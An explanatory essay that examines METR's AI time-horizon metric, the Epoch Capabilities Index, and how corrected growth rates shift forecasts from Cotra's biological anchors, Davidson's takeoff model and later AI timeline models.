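METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) describe the procedure and reanalyze the data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

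1. METR assembles software tasks, each with instructions and a program that scores the result. The January 2026 version has 228 tasks.
2. Software engineers attempt each task, typically about four times. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For 29% of the tasks it uses an expert's figure instead, mostly because too few people succeeded.
3. The model attempts each task several times without help. METR records whether it succeeds and ignores how long it takes.
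4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success, p, to the task's length, t:

   ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log2(t).

5. At a 50% chance of success the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β).
6. METR plots the horizons of record-setting models against their release dates, with horizons on a logarithmic axis, and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time.

Suppose α is 4.8, β is 0.6 and t is in minutes. The horizon is then 2^8, or 256 minutes. For an 80% chance of success, the left side is ln(4), and the task length falls to 52 minutes. A model with a four-hour horizon therefore can't reliably do whatever a person does in four hours. The model itself may take minutes or days to complete a task.

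Much of the uncertainty in the 50% figure is about which tasks a model can do, rather than chance differences between attempts at the same task. If repeated attempts were independent, the fitted curves would predict that a model's attempts at a given task all succeed or all fail in about 60% of cases. Nguyen and Fithian found that this happens in 83%. Running a model again on a task it has failed therefore helps less than the 50% suggests.

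Release dates enter only in the last step, so the exponential trend comes from the data rather than the method. But Nguyen and Fithian doubt that multiplying the horizon by a given factor is always equally hard. When they let difficulty vary freely with task length, they found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, and that difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their curve predicted results on tasks held back from the fit better than the straight-line version did.

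### How fast horizons double

METR has published several doubling times. *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 revision, gives the figures for the first two sets of tasks. The last row comes from METR's report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026).

| Set of tasks | Models from | Doubling time | Growth per year | Wait for a thousandfold increase |
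|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 170 tasks (March 2025) | 2019 | 196 days, which METR calls 7 months | 3.6× | 5.3 years |
| First | 2023 | 165 days | 4.6× | 4.5 years |
| First | 2024 | 109 days | 10× | 3.0 years |
| Second, 228 tasks (January 2026) | 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× | 3.6 years |
| Second | 2024 | 89 days | 17× | 2.4 years |
| Third, with longer tasks (November 2026) | Current rate | about 3.6 months | 10× | 3.0 years |

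Switching to the second set of tasks changed METR's estimates for existing models enough to shorten the doubling time from 165 to 131 days. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Changing the start date has a larger effect, shortening the doubling time on the second set from 131 days to 89.

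The November figure is hard to check against the earlier ones. The leading model's time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks. That is 4.8 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months, which is a little slower than one every 3.6 months, but the two horizons come from different tasks.

Errors in the human times matter less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with allowances for failed attempts and for the small number of people who tried each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. At the current rate, an error of 2.3 would shift the date when models reach a given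 horizon by about four months. A bias that grows with task length would be more serious. For example, if METR's strongest engineers worked mainly on the hardest tasks, the longest tasks would look too short. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

The estimates are weakest for the newest models because few of the tasks are still too hard for them. In January, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. This weakness affected a forecast that Cotra (2026) describes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In mid-January 2026, Cotra extrapolated from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours and predicted a leading horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Within two months, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative.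 But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which spans 13 months of progress at the current rate. November's estimate of 27 hours is not far from the original forecast, though it comes from harder tasks.

### The same progress as a straight line

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. It uses the equation

score = σ(a × (C − D)),

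where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns the difference into a score between 0 and 100%. Epoch AI finds the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores together.

At the frontier, the index rises linearly, by about 14 points a year, while time horizons grow exponentially. In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that the two graphs are essentially the same picture with different axes, although readers often take the first to show steady improvement and the second an explosion. The two measures use almost identical equations, except that METR measures a task's difficulty as the logarithm of the time it takes a human. A model's ability in METR's equation is therefore the logarithm of its time horizon, so when ability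 rises linearly, the horizon grows exponentially.

The following projection shows the relation in round numbers. It starts from a model with an index of 150 and a horizon of one hour, and applies the current rates.

| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 150 | 164 | 178 | 192 |
| Growth in the index over the year | | 9.3% | 8.5% | 7.9% |
| Time horizon | 1 hour | 10 hours | 100 hours | 1,000 hours |
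| Logarithm of the horizon (base 10) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

At these rates, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 4.2 points on the index. The index has no natural zero, so the percentages in the second row are meaningless and are not evidence that progress is slowing. Lewis notes that GPT-5's score rose from 2.7 on the first version of the index to 150 now only because Epoch AI changed the scale.

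Counting completed tasks also gives a straight line. Lewis finds that on METR's tasks, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to a rise of about 6 percentage points in the share of tasks a model completes. A model that improves from 50% to 62% has therefore roughly quadrupled its horizon.

### Whether progress sped up in 2024

Rescaling an axis can straighten a curve, but it usually doesn't remove a sudden bend. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI looked for such a bend in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data for each measure and compared how well they predicted the next six months, then repeated this, adding more of the data each time.

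Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions on these three. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well, so the test supports a speed-up but doesn't establish its shape. Epoch AI also warns that the three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models by trial and error.

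WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, a setup developers haven't trained models for as much. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

Lewis offers a different explanation, that the tests changed and the pace of progress did not. Benchmarks released since 2024 focus on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and they separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. METR's tasks are similarly divided. About a quarter are single actions that take people very little time, while most of the rest require many steps in a row. On a ten-step task, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes 35% of its attempts, and a model that gets 95% right finishes 60%. Steady improvement would therefore look faster once models reached the longer tasks.

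Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. The WeirdML result fits the explanation, since that measure used one benchmark throughout, but it also fits Epoch AI's explanation. The choice between them matters less for extrapolating horizons, because future models will be tested on long tasks, where the faster rate applies under both explanations. It matters more if the bend is used as proof that AI research itself sped up.

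### Is there a scale on which AI doubles?

Saying that something has doubled requires a scale with a true zero, and saying that it improved by the same amount in two periods requires a scale with equal steps. The Kelvin scale has both. Celsius has equal steps but no true zero, so 20 degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as 10. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has a true zero or equal steps, and that benchmarks can show only which model is better.

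Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test isn't 50% better at mathematics than someone who gets 4. A one-point gap might reflect a larger difference in ability in some parts of the test's range than in others, and there would be no way to tell from the scores.

The ECI has a more complicated version of the same problem, because its equal steps depend on the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI chose. A curve made of straight segments fits the benchmark data about equally well but spaces the models differently. Even if one curve were clearly right, the index would measure how readily models answer benchmark questions, and their usefulness might not rise in proportion. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that a moderate recent rise in the index produced a large increase in the amount of research work AI can do.

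Time horizons have a true zero and meaningful multiples, since two hours is twice one hour, but they measure tasks rather than ability. Lewis argues that the time people need rises exponentially with a task's difficulty, and that a less able person takes some multiple as long as a more able person. For example, a mathematics student might need weeks for a problem that a professor solves in an hour, but few people would call the professor hundreds of times as capable. If this is right, steady improvement in ability would produce exponential growth in horizons, for people as well as for AI.

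Treating the horizon as a direct measure of capability also has odd consequences. Lewis gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6, released within three months, a horizon of 719. By that measure, the 426 minutes added in one update would be a larger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Someone could accept that conclusion, but it is implausible enough to be a good reason not to call a model with double the horizon "twice as capable".

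Some news reports treat a doubling of the time horizon as a doubling of capability. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) presents METR's trend as AI "getting twice as good" every seven months. With the slope in the earlier example, doubling the horizon raises a model's success rate on tasks at its old horizon from 50% to 65%, an improvement few people would describe as twice as good.

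The lack of a scale has become a practical problem. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that depends on capabilities progressing twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research. If the doubling time of horizons falls from six months to three, the logarithm of the horizon rises twice as fast, but the yearly growth factor quadruples, from 4 to 16.

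METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used AECI, a capability index for Anthropic, and found progress 1.9 times as fast as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't judge how much the result depends on the index. On Epoch AI's index, the frontier as a whole has stayed on its trend of 14 points a year.

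Comparing how long people take to do the same task with different models gives a ratio that doesn't depend on any scale of capability. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot experiment that randomly assigned people to use either Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in 8, a speed-up of 1.8. The experiment covered only one task.

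### Thresholds instead of units

The best reply to Lewis is that most forecasts don't need a unit of capability. A company that wants to hand over a month-long software project needs to know when a model can complete one. Similarly, a thermometer with uneven markings still shows when water boils if the boiling point is marked. Task length is useful in this way because people already plan and pay for work by the hour, while an ECI score of 180 has no such meaning.

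The reply also holds whether the axis shows the logarithm of horizons or the ECI. A straight line through either gives the same date for a month-long horizon, as long as the two measures keep moving together. If the horizon is now 27 hours and grows tenfold a year, it reaches a working month of 167 hours in nine and a half months.

But the date still depends on whether the forecaster extends a straight line on a logarithmic axis or a linear one. A tenfold increase to 27 hours in one year is also an increase of about 24 hours, and at 24 hours a year, a month-long horizon is almost six years away. The reason to prefer the logarithmic axis is that horizons have followed a roughly straight line on it since 2019. That is good evidence for the next few doublings but weaker evidence for horizons of years, because METR has no tasks that long, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should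 keep rising with length in the same way.

The threshold also has to mean the same thing on the job as on the test. Nguyen and Fithian cite two cases in which human time predicted AI success poorly, one for video understanding and one for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. METR's November report included work that requires judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard for an employee, including the two that top the ECI.

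In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tries to measure the gap with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from the ECI were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models of September 2026, the extrapolated horizon is 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, implying that OpenAI's figure is about 12 minutes.

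Part of this gap probably comes from the extrapolation rather than from METR's tests. Time horizons at 80% success are normally several times shorter than at 50%, yet METR's own report, two months later, estimates a 50% horizon of 27 hours for the best public models. The 80% figure also depends on how many requests nobody could complete as written. If those made up more than a fifth of the work, no model could reach 80% success at any task length.

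The size of the gap matters less to a forecaster than whether it is constant. If it stays at a factor of 33, which is about five doublings, it delays any threshold by 18 months at the current rate. If horizons on real work double more slowly, the delay keeps growing and the benchmark's doubling time is the wrong one to use. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. Four months of data from one company can't establish whether the gap is constant, but a longer record could.

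### What slower chips imply for AI

Over the past few years, time horizons doubled every few months, and on most of METR's estimates their growth sped up. Meanwhile, logic density was doubling only every four or five years, a dollar bought twice as much computation every 21 months, and clock speeds had barely risen for two decades. This record doesn't fit the argument some people make that AI will slow down because Moore's law is ending.

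Slower chip progress would have a limited effect while spending keeps rising. Without the gains from cheaper computation, training compute would double about every 6.9 months instead of 5.2. If horizon growth slowed in proportion, the doubling time for horizons would rise from 3.6 months to about 4.8. Assuming a proportional slowdown overstates the effect if some progress, such as better data, doesn't depend on compute.

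Budgets matter far more. If budgets stopped growing while chips kept improving at the present rate, training compute would double every 21 months and, on the same assumption, horizons would double about every 15 months.

Training methods could also cause a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons*, written after the January revision, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, because reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers) would by then use a sizable share of compute and could no longer grow much faster than the total. In November 2026 horizons were still growing tenfold a year.

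## Forecasts recalculated with corrected growth rates

To turn growth in effective compute into a date, a forecaster also needs to know how much the AI requires. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 *Draft report on AI timelines*, often called the biological anchors report, is the best-known attempt to combine the two. It estimates when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra's median was about 2050. Many current forecasts are some 20 years earlier, and growth rates explain part of the difference.

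### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra first estimated how much training compute transformative AI would need with 2020 methods. Nobody had trained such a model, so she based her estimates on biology.

| Basis of the estimate | Median requirement in 2020, FLOP | Requirement halves every | Most that better methods can save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation in one human lifetime | 10^28 | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
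| Brain-sized network, short tasks | 10^31 | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Information in the human genome | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Brain-sized network, medium tasks | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Brain-sized network, long tasks | 10^38 | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
| Computation over all of evolution | 10^41 | 2 years | 100,000-fold |

Task length here is how long the model has to work before it can learn from the result. For short tasks, this ranges from a second to about 17 minutes. Longer tasks require more compute per training example. Cotra gave every row a probability and combined them into one distribution.

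Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* collects Cotra's reasons for her growth rates. Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years, starting from 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2020. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025 and $100 billion in 2040, based on how much the largest technology companies could fund from cash and borrowing. She described this as doubling every two years, though a hundredfold rise in 15 years is one doubling every 2.3 years. She expected spending to level off later at 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, about the scale of the Manhattan and Apollo projects.

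For algorithmic efficiency, Cotra started from Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time for image recognition and an informal summary of older research that gave 13 to 36 months. She then slowed the rate to one halving every 2 to 3.5 years, because image recognition is a narrow task with a clear score that researchers can work on directly. They can't do this for transformative AI, which nobody has trained yet, so improvements would have to carry over from other tasks. Halving the compute required might also take separate advances in vision, language and motor control. Cotra wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in this adjustment, and that she had spent less time on efficiency than on any other main part of the model.

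The row for medium tasks illustrates the calculation. By 2040, a dollar buys 256 times as much computation as in 2020, so $100 billion buys 2.6 × 10^30 FLOP. Better methods have reduced the computation required 1,000-fold, the most that Cotra allowed, to 3 × 10^31 FLOP. The largest affordable run is still 12 times too small. If spending kept doubling every two years, a developer could afford the required run in 2044. Slower growth in spending would delay it.

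Across all the rows, the model gave an 8% chance that a developer could afford transformative AI by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast to about 2040. Her earlier forecast was for an AI that could do nearly all remote work. The most important reason for the change was that she now thought automating most AI research would be enough, since that would soon lead to AI that could do the rest. A model could probably learn AI research from short tasks, which take less computation to train on. Cotra also concluded that a dollar had bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had assumed.

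### Which growth rates were wrong

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026) attributes the late date in Cotra's forecast mostly to underestimated efficiency gains. Her model assumed efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, but the article puts the actual rate at 200%, a tripling. Combined with 3.6-fold annual growth in training compute, this makes effective compute grow 10.7-fold a year.

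The article also gives 3.6 as the yearly growth in effective compute that Cotra and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, had expected. That figure doesn't match either model.

| | Training compute, growth per year | Efficiency, growth per year | Effective compute, growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's model, 2020–2025 | 4.2× | 1.2× to 1.4× | 5.1× to 5.9× |
| Cotra's model, 2025–2040 | 1.9× | 1.2× to 1.4× | 2.3× to 2.6× |
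| Davidson's model, original settings | 1.9× | 1.3× | 2.5× |
| Actual growth, according to Astral Codex Ten | 3.6× | 3.0× | 10.7× |
| Actual growth, with Epoch AI's current figure for training compute | 5× | 3× | 15× |

Cotra's model predicted training compute well up to 2025. A billion dollars at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar buys 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, slightly less than Grok 4 used. But from 2025 on, the model assumes that training compute grows 1.9-fold a year instead of 5-fold. This difference accounts for slightly more than half of the shortfall in effective compute on a logarithmic scale, and efficiency accounts for the rest. So the article's diagnosis fits the years up to 2025 better than the years after, which matter more for a forecast of 2050.

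Cotra's decision to slow the 16-month figure also explains only about 30% of the gap between 30% and 200% annual growth, again on a logarithmic scale. Without the adjustment, she would have assumed growth of 68% a year. Most of the error was already in the 16-month figure. Astral Codex Ten attributes this to AlexNet being an easy target, but Erdil and Besiroglu found much faster progress even at AlexNet's level of accuracy.

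### Davidson's model with newer data

Nothing that happens in Cotra's model changes its growth rates. In Davidson's model, which *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* summarizes, hardware and efficiency improve faster when developers spend more on research, and AI can do some of that research. By Davidson's central estimate, going from an AI that can do 1% of tasks to one that can do 20% takes 100 times more effective compute, and going from 20% to all of them takes another 10,000 times more. Doing them all means doing every task that people did for pay in 2020, at a competitive cost and after at most a year of setup. Davidson estimated that this would take 10^36 FLOP with 2022 methods, and the model met that requirement around 2040.

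In 2025 John Crox reran the model with two changes. One raised the growth of effective compute from 2.5-fold to about 12-fold a year, based on Epoch AI's estimates. To make efficiency triple each year, Crox had research inputs grow 2.4-fold annually, because in this model one doubling of inputs produces 1.25 doublings of efficiency, and 2.4^1.25 is about 3.

The other change concerned what AI could already do. Crox estimated that the best models of late 2024 could do 2.5% of AI research tasks, with 1% to 10% plausible. If the 2.5% estimate is right, full automation would take about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, 5,000 times less than Davidson had assumed.

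| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | about 2040 |
| Faster growth in compute and efficiency | late 2034 |
| Higher estimate of present automation | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Faster growth alone saves about five years, and the lower requirement alone saves eight. Together they save 11 instead of 13, because cutting the requirement saves less time when growth is fast. The lower requirement has the larger effect in this model, but it is less well supported than the faster growth, since Crox admits that the 2.5% is hard to ground in data.

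Astral Codex Ten reports that Epoch AI's numbers bring Davidson's model to 2030, but that date also depends on a second change, new estimates of present automation. It is Crox's mean across three scenarios, all of which use the new estimates. The central scenario reaches full automation in 2027 or 2028, even though growth in compute and efficiency gradually slows. The conservative scenario assumes that 2024 models could do only 1% of research tasks, that the gap to full automation is 100 times wider, and that growth slows sharply. It reaches full automation in about 2035. The aggressive scenario reaches it by the end of 2026, which plainly won't happen, since only a few weeks remain. The mean of the other two scenarios is 2031.

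### How long twelve orders of magnitude take

Astral Codex Ten describes the increase in training compute in Cotra's model as twelve orders of magnitude, or about 40 doublings. That is roughly the increase from GPT-3 to a training run of 3 × 10^35 FLOP. The table shows how long 40 doublings would take at several constant growth rates.

| Growth per year | Quantity with this growth rate | Wait for twelve orders of magnitude | Added wait if the requirement is ten times higher |
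|---|---|---|---|
| 1.41× | Moore's law, doubling every two years | 80 years | 6.6 years |
| 1.49× | Price-performance of AI chips | 69 years | 5.8 years |
| 2.5× | Effective compute in Davidson's original model | 30 years | 2.5 years |
| 5× | Training compute | 17 years | 1.4 years |
| 10.7× | Effective compute, according to Astral Codex Ten | 12 years | 1.0 year |
| 15× | Training compute, with efficiency tripling each year | 10 years | 0.9 years |

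Counting from 2020, the 2.5-fold rate gives 2050, the same year as Cotra's median. The 10.7-fold rate gives late 2031. Growth of 3.6-fold would have given 2042, another sign that it isn't the rate in the original models. Using the two-year doubling of Moore's law for the whole calculation would give 2100.

Raising the annual growth rate from 2.5-fold to 10.7-fold brings the forecast date forward by more than 18 years. Getting the same shift at the slower rate would mean lowering the requirement by a factor of more than 20 million. A tenfold error in the requirement also shifts the date less at the faster rate, by about one year instead of two and a half.

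Growth rates change over time in both Cotra's model and Davidson's, and the limits on growth strongly affect later dates. The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's forecast was mostly an assumption that Moore's law would continue. Astral Codex Ten replies that Moore's law hardly ended up mattering. Both have a point. Once spending reaches 1% of GDP and better methods reach their limit, only price-performance and GDP still grow in Cotra's model. If GDP grows 3% a year, affordable compute then doubles every 27 months, which is close to Moore's law. Developers would have to wait for cheaper chips to meet any remaining requirements. At the corrected rates, though, they would meet most of the requirements before reaching those limits.

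### The requirement could be the larger error

Researchers can check growth rates against data every year, but they can't check estimates of the compute needed for transformative AI until someone has trained it. According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra's combined distribution for that compute spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, which would take over 19 years to cross at 10.7-fold annual growth.

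Astral Codex Ten argues that the choice of anchor matters little, because the highest and lowest estimates cancel out and removing them barely changes the result. That may be true of the median, but long tasks require ten million times as much computation as short ones, a gap that takes 18 years to close at 2.5-fold annual growth and 7 years at 10.7-fold. Nor does the fact that two bad estimates cancel out show that the middle one is right. The evolutionary anchor counts computation in animals' nervous systems, nearly all of it in nematode worms, and it is hard to see how that total is relevant to training a computer.

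The article also uses METR's time horizons to rule out the anchor for tasks that last seconds. But METR's time horizons describe what a model can do after training, while Cotra's task length describes the examples a model learns from. A model trained mostly to predict the next token, which takes about a second of work, can still complete tasks that take people hours.

Cotra's revision is evidence that the requirement matters. A commenter at Astral Codex Ten points out that her 2022 update lists about five changes, none of which simply raises the rate of algorithmic progress. Most of the ten-year change in her forecast came from a lower bar for transformative AI and a higher starting point for computation per dollar.

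Cotra treated the requirement as a distribution but the growth rates as fixed numbers. Marius Hobbhahn, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, thought this made the model overconfident. If Cotra had treated the growth rates as uncertain too, the model would probably have given early dates a higher probability than the 8% it gave to 2030.

### Agreement with current opinion is weak evidence

Astral Codex Ten finds 2030 appealing partly because it "matches the current vibes". But transformative AI hasn't arrived, so the match only shows that the model's forecast fits what its readers now believe. The model has so many adjustable inputs that someone could have made it match popular opinion in almost any year.

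A 2022 forecasting tournament shows how far the inputs to Cotra's model can move the date. The Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, about several quantities close to those inputs, and Hadshar put their median answers into the model.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Most expensive training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
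| Spending on that run doubles every | 2 to 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Compute requirement halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Median date for transformative AI | 2050 | about 2090 |

The superforecasters expected faster progress in efficiency than Cotra did, but with their inputs the model still gave a date 40 years later than hers. The biggest reason was that they expected spending to grow more slowly. They mostly started from the cost of recent training runs and applied a modest multiple, whereas Cotra asked how much companies could eventually afford. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimates showed that the $35 million forecast for 2024 was too low.

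The comparison isn't exact, because the tournament's questions were about retail chip prices and efficiency in image recognition. They didn't cover the compute requirement, which *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* calls a very important driver of the results. The superforecasters also didn't accept the rest of Cotra's model. They gave a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by 2070, while the model with their inputs gives 35%.

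Better-measured growth rates are still an improvement, because the data behind them don't depend on anyone's opinion about when AI will arrive. They support a date earlier than 2050 for any fixed requirement, but they can't establish 2030, which also depends on the 2.5% estimate of present automation or a similar one.

### If compute growth slows

The 12-year wait assumes that effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year throughout. If budgets stop rising after 2028, training compute would grow only as fast as price-performance, 1.49-fold a year. Efficiency might keep tripling every year, but if some of the gains depend on larger training runs, it would slow too, perhaps to the 1.9-fold a year that Forethought's figures imply for a constant budget. The table counts from the start of 2020.

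| Growth after 2028 | Twelve orders of magnitude | Fifteen orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown, 10.7× a year | late 2031 | mid-2034 |
| Slower compute, efficiency still tripling, 4.5× | early 2033 | late 2037 |
| Slower compute and efficiency, 2.8× | early 2035 | late 2041 |

The slowdown delays the forecast date by one and a half to three and a half years for the lower requirement. For the higher one, the delay is three to seven years, because developers have to achieve more of the growth at the slower rate. As growth slows, errors in the estimated requirement again have a large effect on the forecast date.

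*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, applies similar reasoning to METR's time horizons. It assumes that better methods come from experiments, that experiments are limited by the compute available for them, and that new ideas get harder to find. When experimental compute grows at a steady rate, efficiency then settles into growing at a rate proportional to it. If training compute and experimental compute also grow together, the result is

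growth of horizon = s × (1 + r) × growth of compute,

with all growth rates on a logarithmic scale. Here s is how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute and r is how strongly efficiency responds to experimental compute. Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of horizons.

The paper estimates s at about 0.45 from the Llama and Qwen models, and cites an estimate of about 0.95 for r. With those values, horizons should grow almost as fast as compute, as OpenAI's did from 2018 to 2025. That agreement is encouraging, although the estimate of s is based on only two families of models.

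The assumption about experiments is the most doubtful. If researchers' labor also matters, as it surely does to some extent, horizons would depend less on compute. The paper calculates that halving the growth of compute would then reduce the growth of horizons by about 45% instead of 50%, as long as the number of researchers kept growing at its past rate. The result would be different if AI took over the research, because the supply of labor could then grow much faster, but the paper assumes this doesn't happen.

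Whitfill and colleagues use OpenAI's reported spending forecasts to project future compute, with growth slowing from about 2028. Models would reach a 50% horizon of one month in 2033 with this slowdown, compared with 2029 without it. At an 80% success rate, the delay is longer, at seven years, because 80% horizons are shorter than 50% horizons at any given time, so more of the growth has to happen after compute growth slows.

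These results also assume that s stays constant, but there is weak evidence in the data that it falls as models get larger. When the researchers allowed for this, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven.

The baseline in this paper is now out of date because it assumes that horizons double every seven months. At the rate METR reported in November 2026, models would reach a one-month horizon in 2027, before the slowdown begins, and the four-year delay would disappear. There would still be a delay at longer horizons. On the current trend, models would reach a horizon of ten working years, or about 20,000 hours, in late 2029. If the growth rate halved at the start of 2029, they would reach it in mid-2030. If budgets stopped growing and the doubling time lengthened to 15 months, they would reach it in early 2032. These dates are useful mainly for illustrating the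 size of the delay.

### What the AI Futures model extrapolates

Later forecasters have mostly kept effective compute and replaced the biological anchors. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) argues that benchmarks now give better evidence than comparisons with the brain about how much effective compute is needed. In this model, effective compute drives progress, and METR's time horizons are used to estimate how much of it an "automated coder" needs. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

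Unlike a straight extrapolation of time horizons, the model accounts for AI speeding up research and for the possibility that each doubling of the horizon takes less effective compute than the last. The AI Futures forecasters expect this decrease because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches.

According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing only how fast the doublings get easier can move the predicted date of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. It is also unclear how long a time horizon an automated coder would need.

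AI Futures Project's December 2025 model gave dates three to five years later than the group's previous model, mainly because the forecasters lowered their estimates of how much AI would speed up research before it could automate coding. Daniel Kokotajlo then moved his median forecast for an automated coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

By mid-2026, the AI Futures Project preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means no benefit, so the quantity that doubles is the uplift minus 1:

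wait = log2((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1)) × doubling time.

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. These estimates imply 4.2 doublings, which would take 21 months and end in spring 2028. Raising the required uplift to 32, the median in the full model, adds less than four months. The present uplift matters far more. If it were 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the wait would be 44 months.

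The evidence for the doubling time comes mostly from engineers' own estimates of how much AI helps them. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Subtracting 1 from each figure gives the benefit from AI, which grew 12-fold, or doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the model in the later survey was above the long-term trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again in deference to colleagues. Engineers may overestimate the benefit, but if they do so by a constant factor, the doubling time is unchanged, although the estimate of present uplift is too high and the forecast date too early.

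The project also extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Uplift, revenue and time horizons give similar dates, which Kokotajlo takes as a reason for somewhat more confidence. This is only a modest reason, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods. They acknowledge that they may have leaned toward their existing views without noticing, and one of them had seen results from the simplified uplift model before setting his own inputs for uplift.

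### METR's simpler model

Thomas Kwa of METR replaced the AI Futures model's 33 parameters with eight and left out time horizons altogether. In METR's version, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do depends directly on effective compute:

share automated = 1 ÷ (1 + (E ÷ effective compute)^v).

E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v is how quickly AI's share of tasks rises from there. The share approaches 100% but never reaches it. People do the remaining tasks, which limit the pace, so automating 99% of tasks makes human labor at most 100 times as productive.

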